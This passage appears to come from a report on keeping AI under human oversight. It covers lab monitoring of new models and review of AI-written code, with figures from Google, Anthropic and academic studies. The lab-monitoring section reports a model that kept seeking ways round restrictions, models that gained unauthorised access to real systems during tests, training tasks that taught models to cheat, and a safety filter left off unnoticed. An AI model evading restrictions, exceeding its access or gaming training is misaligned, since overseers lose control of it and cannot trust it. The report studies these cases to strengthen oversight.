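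Loan officers who use the tool every day may notice a change before any test detects it. The lender should make it easy for them to report changes, and should keep the letter, the answer and the time of the request so that someone can run the same letter again. The lender also needs a fallback, because it may not be able to restore the previous version as OpenAI could. The fallback might be a second supplier, or officers who can still check the letters themselves.

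### Monitoring models inside the laboratories

Laboratories often use new models themselves before selling them, which lets them find problems while few people are exposed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how internal use revealed behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI had given staff limited, monitored use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

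OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. Its older controls had checked each action separately, but a series of acceptable steps can still lead to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But it had built them in response to incidents like these, so they may work less well against a new kind of failure. After the test, OpenAI restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that laboratories must combine tests with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause. In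 April 2025, by contrast, it had released the flattering update to all its users within two days.

A limited release helps only if someone monitors it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring had largely missed such tests. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company did not begin looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has also said that its pre-release checks gave no warning of a problem this severe, and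 that it has since added tests for it.

Anthropic also had trouble combining people with automated monitors. Its models practise on large numbers of training tasks, and a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. Monitors flag suspicious tasks, and a person decides whether each flag is right. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after repairing them.

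Even so, reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag and also wants to make the monitors more precise, so false alarms may have been part of the problem. It does not say what share of the flags were correct, so it is unclear whether the reviewers trusted their own judgement too much or had become used to alerts that were usually wrong, like nurses with a sepsis alarm.

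A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting disabled a safety filter for outside contractors for eleven months. It also stopped the filter from recording what it would have blocked, so reviewers had nothing to find. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said other such gaps had become more likely. An organisation can guard against this by regularly sending a harmless test message that the filter ought to block, then checking that the filter blocked it and that a record reached the people responsible.

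## Software teams reviewing more AI-written code than before

Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. Many software teams have the same problem with code. Programmers who use AI can write far more changes than before, but on most teams another person is still supposed to read each change before it takes effect.

A programmer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, a set of edits with a short description. A colleague reads it, may ask for corrections, and approves it. The team then merges it into the main version of the program. The reviewer mostly looks at the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Suppose the lender's programmers rewrite the calculation of how much an applicant can borrow. The new lines treat income as yearly, but a file outside the change stores it as monthly. Everything in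 the diff looks correct, so the reviewer will miss the mistake unless they know about the other file or look for it.

An automated test could catch this error without a person. It runs the program on a chosen case, such as an applicant whose correct limit is $20,000, and reports a failure if the program gives a different limit. Such tests, like the lender's test letters for a rented language model, cover only the cases someone thought of. They also can't show whether the lending rule is sensible or whether other programmers will understand the code next year.

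### What Google and Anthropic report

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The share was 25% in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

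Both companies sell AI coding tools, and nobody outside them has checked either figure. Google's figure covers new code, while Anthropic's counts lines merged into the software it runs. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that claim when it first circulated. Neither company is typical. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new functions in the programming language Python by American users of the code-sharing site GitHub.

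These percentages do not measure how carefully anyone read the code, because an engineer can approve a change after an hour's study or a glance.

### A company that set out to double its output

The best evidence on what happens to code review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

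The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this rise. Developers started using AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after, and with that of colleagues in the same month. They mainly estimate that AI had raised a given developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Some stricter methods gave smaller effects that could be due to chance. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not submit more changes simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

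The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Combining these figures with the published review rates shows roughly what happened for every 100 changes the company used to handle:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
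| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| An AI tool reviewed (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

The number of changes that reviewers commented on grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. But nearly nine-tenths of the additional changes received either an approval without comment or no human review. Reviewers who approve without comment may have read the change carefully but, as with a loan officer who agrees with the model, the record does not show how closely they looked.

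Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The average wait across the company rose in 2025. It then fell because the company let more changes bypass the review queue, not because reviewers had become faster. The slowest tenth of changes that received comments still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise.

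### What a steady revert rate shows

Less human review did not lead to an obvious rise in failures. The share of changes that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, also fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, because if human reviewers had been catching many faults that quickly break the program, reverts should have risen when they reviewed less.

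The merge rate is less informative because it partly measures how strict the reviewers are. A team that approved everything would have a merge rate of 100%.

The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays steady. If 2% of changes need reverting, a company that makes 1,000 changes has 20 failures, and one that makes 3,100 has 62. Customers notice the number of failures. In the study, a developer's reverts increased with AI use, though more slowly than their total output.

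Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody notices soon and faults that a team repairs with a new change instead of undoing the old one. If the lender's software set some borrowing limits slightly too high, the first sign might be missed payments a year later. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were busier in general rather than fixing the AI's mistakes.

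None of these measures shows whether the code is becoming harder to maintain, a cost that might take years to appear.

He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope", not an industry average. The company was young and enthusiastic about AI, had many new code repositories (stores of a project's files) and set no limit on spending. Among developers who submitted changes, monthly spending on one tool rose from $42 to $856 per person. Even here, AI increased output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could have been chance. A bank whose main system dates from the 1990s should expect a smaller increase than this company had.

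### Far more code, slightly more software

A pull request is only one step towards a usable product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through later steps as well. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

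| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing, but people still have to review pull requests and prepare releases. The researchers estimate how well additional code can replace human effort at each step, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. Their estimate is 0.25, which means that code replaces human effort poorly. If code *X* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally, this value gives

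output = (½ × *X*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. (The equal weights are an assumption for this example.)

The data fit this explanation without proving it. Developers may instead be using AI for experiments they never meant to release, or putting more improvements into each release. Some of the extra code may be padding, since lines of code rose far more than any other measure. The app-store result could mean the new apps are poor or customers have not yet found them, and Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as the lender's.

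He and colleagues provide more direct evidence that review is a bottleneck, because they observed the queue. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code. It adds that its employees now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Choosing among them is a second bottleneck, which better reviewing would not remove. Teams may also need more time to make sure that separately written changes work together.

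### When changes double and reviewers' hours do not

Suppose the lender's programmers submit 100 changes a week and its reviewers have 50 hours to read them, or 30 minutes each. If AI doubles the number of changes, the reviewers can spend 15 minutes on each, or keep spending 30 minutes and leave half unread. Any other plan is a mixture of the two:

minutes per review = reviewers' total minutes / (number of changes × share reviewed)

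In a hypothetical team, one change in ten contains a fault, and reviewers catch 60% of faults if they spend 30 minutes on each change, or 40% if they spend 15. With 100 changes a week and 30 minutes for each, they miss 4 faults. If the number of changes doubles but the total review time doesn't, they miss 12 faults by halving the time for each change, or 14 by skipping a random half, which is at least three times as many as before.

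The lender can do better by choosing which changes to spend the time on. In this example, whose figures are all invented, 50 of the 200 changes affect payments or credit decisions, where a missed fault costs $10,000. A missed fault elsewhere costs $500. Reviewers catch 30% of faults in 10 minutes and 75% in an hour.

| Minutes on each of the 50 risky changes | Minutes on each of the other 150 | Faults missed | Cost of missed faults |
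|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 12 | $34,500 |
| 30 | 10 | 12.5 | $25,250 |
| 60 | 0 | 16.25 | $20,000 |

Each plan takes 50 hours. The last one misses the most faults but costs the least, so a team that counted only faults would choose the wrong plan. Banks apply the same principle by reviewing their most important models most closely.

This works only if the team can recognise a risky change in advance. Programmers in a hurry have a reason to label their own changes as low-risk, so the label should depend on something they do not control, such as which files a change affects. The lender should also have someone read a random sample of the low-risk changes to check that they are harmless. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without a person reviewing them, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

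Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that AI reviewers were more likely to miss bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. They cite earlier research with similar findings for human reviewers. A team can therefore make review easier by asking for smaller changes, each with a single purpose, though this will increase the number of pull requests without producing more software.

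### Tests and AI reviewers

Automated tests save the most human time where the right answer is easy to state, which for the lender includes interest calculations and borrowing limits. But they can miss errors when the AI that wrote the code also writes the tests. If the code uses the income figure incorrectly, the test may expect the same wrong limit, and the code will pass. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that without a separate statement of what the program should do, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself. The lender could have a credit specialist list a few dozen applicants with their correct limits before anyone writes the code.

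To measure how well AI reviewers find bugs, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 past changes from 98 public GitHub projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Human reviewers had found about half of the bugs before the changes were merged, and people had found the rest afterwards. The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. A model from about five months earlier had identified 47.7%.

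By design, human reviewers caught 50% of these bugs. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1%, which would be synergy. But this figure adds the bugs the AI found to those people had found without it, so it assumes that reviewers who see the AI's comments would still find everything they found alone and would accept every correct comment. Earlier experiments on AI advice give little reason to expect this. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

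The benchmark also does not measure false alarms. The best reviewer made about six comments on each change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The rest might be useful or a waste of time. Similarly, a hospital that knew a sepsis alarm's sensitivity but not its positive predictive value would not know what share of its alerts were false.

Performance was up to 25.5% lower on another 800 changes from two large code repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs in those changes were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects. Finding the rest, like finding the lender's income error, required knowledge of other code. Anthropic estimates that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is useful because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but the other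 two-thirds would still have reached customers.

### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

A second check is most valuable when it fails on different cases from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, then

share that both miss = 30% × share of those faults that the second also misses

Two reviewers might each miss 30% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second misses 30% of what the first missed, so 9% of all faults get past both. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 18% get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 30% get through and the second review catches nothing new.

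An AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. A model that handles dates incorrectly when writing code may well miss the same error when reviewing it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* hypothesises that models from one family are not independent checks because they share training data and design.

Some indirect evidence supports it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, chance alone would give about 33%. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. A second review by the same model still has some value. In the paper's own measurements, the findings of reviewers that used the same model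 overlapped by only 52.2%.

None of this shows how often an AI reviewer misses an AI author's bugs in real software. The changes that Yang and colleagues collected date from 2015 to 2026, so people presumably wrote most of them, and an AI reviewer might do worse on code written by a similar model. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes testing this directly by planting known faults and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one. Until someone runs that test, using a different model for review is a sensible precaution with an unknown benefit. The lender would have to ask suppliers which model they use, because two products with different names may run on the same one.

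A team can run a small version of this test itself by comparing which faults its AI and human reviewers miss, much as the lender can test an officer by planting errors in the queue. If people catch many of the faults the AI misses, human review is worthwhile for that kind of code.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* relays a March 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon, after a series of outages, had begun requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's permission for changes made with AI. The newspaper had seen an email from a senior vice-president and a briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI among the factors contributing to the outages. Earlier that month, Amazon's shopping site had been down for nearly six hours.

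The link to AI is weaker than many headlines implied. Only some of the incidents involved AI coding tools, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to a faulty software deployment. It told TechRadar (*Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*) that staff discussed the outages at a regular meeting and that reviewing the site's availability was "part of normal business". The statement neither confirmed nor denied the new rule. Amazon also disputed that job cuts had caused the rise in outages.

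If the report is right, the rule has a clear advantage, because senior engineers are more likely to know about code outside the diff and have the standing to refuse a change. But they are also the scarcest reviewers. If the lender has four of them, each with five hours a week to review 200 changes between them, each change would get six minutes. Many would still receive a silent approval, but under a senior engineer's name. Senior engineers who spend their days approving code may also write less of it and, like AccComp's accountants, gradually lose the knowledge that made their approval valuable.

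A rule based on whether AI helped also stops being selective as AI use spreads. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of changes by the end, so such a rule would have sent almost all of junior staff's changes to senior engineers. The rule could tempt people to hide their use of AI. It would be better to require senior approval for changes to payments or credit decisions, whoever or whatever wrote them.

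A company can also reduce the review load by no longer rewarding volume. In November 2026, Amazon revised its software engineering guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026). He et al. recommend that companies with an output target also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. The company they studied counted merged pull requests, which kept rising while the share of changes that drew a reviewer's comment fell by almost half.
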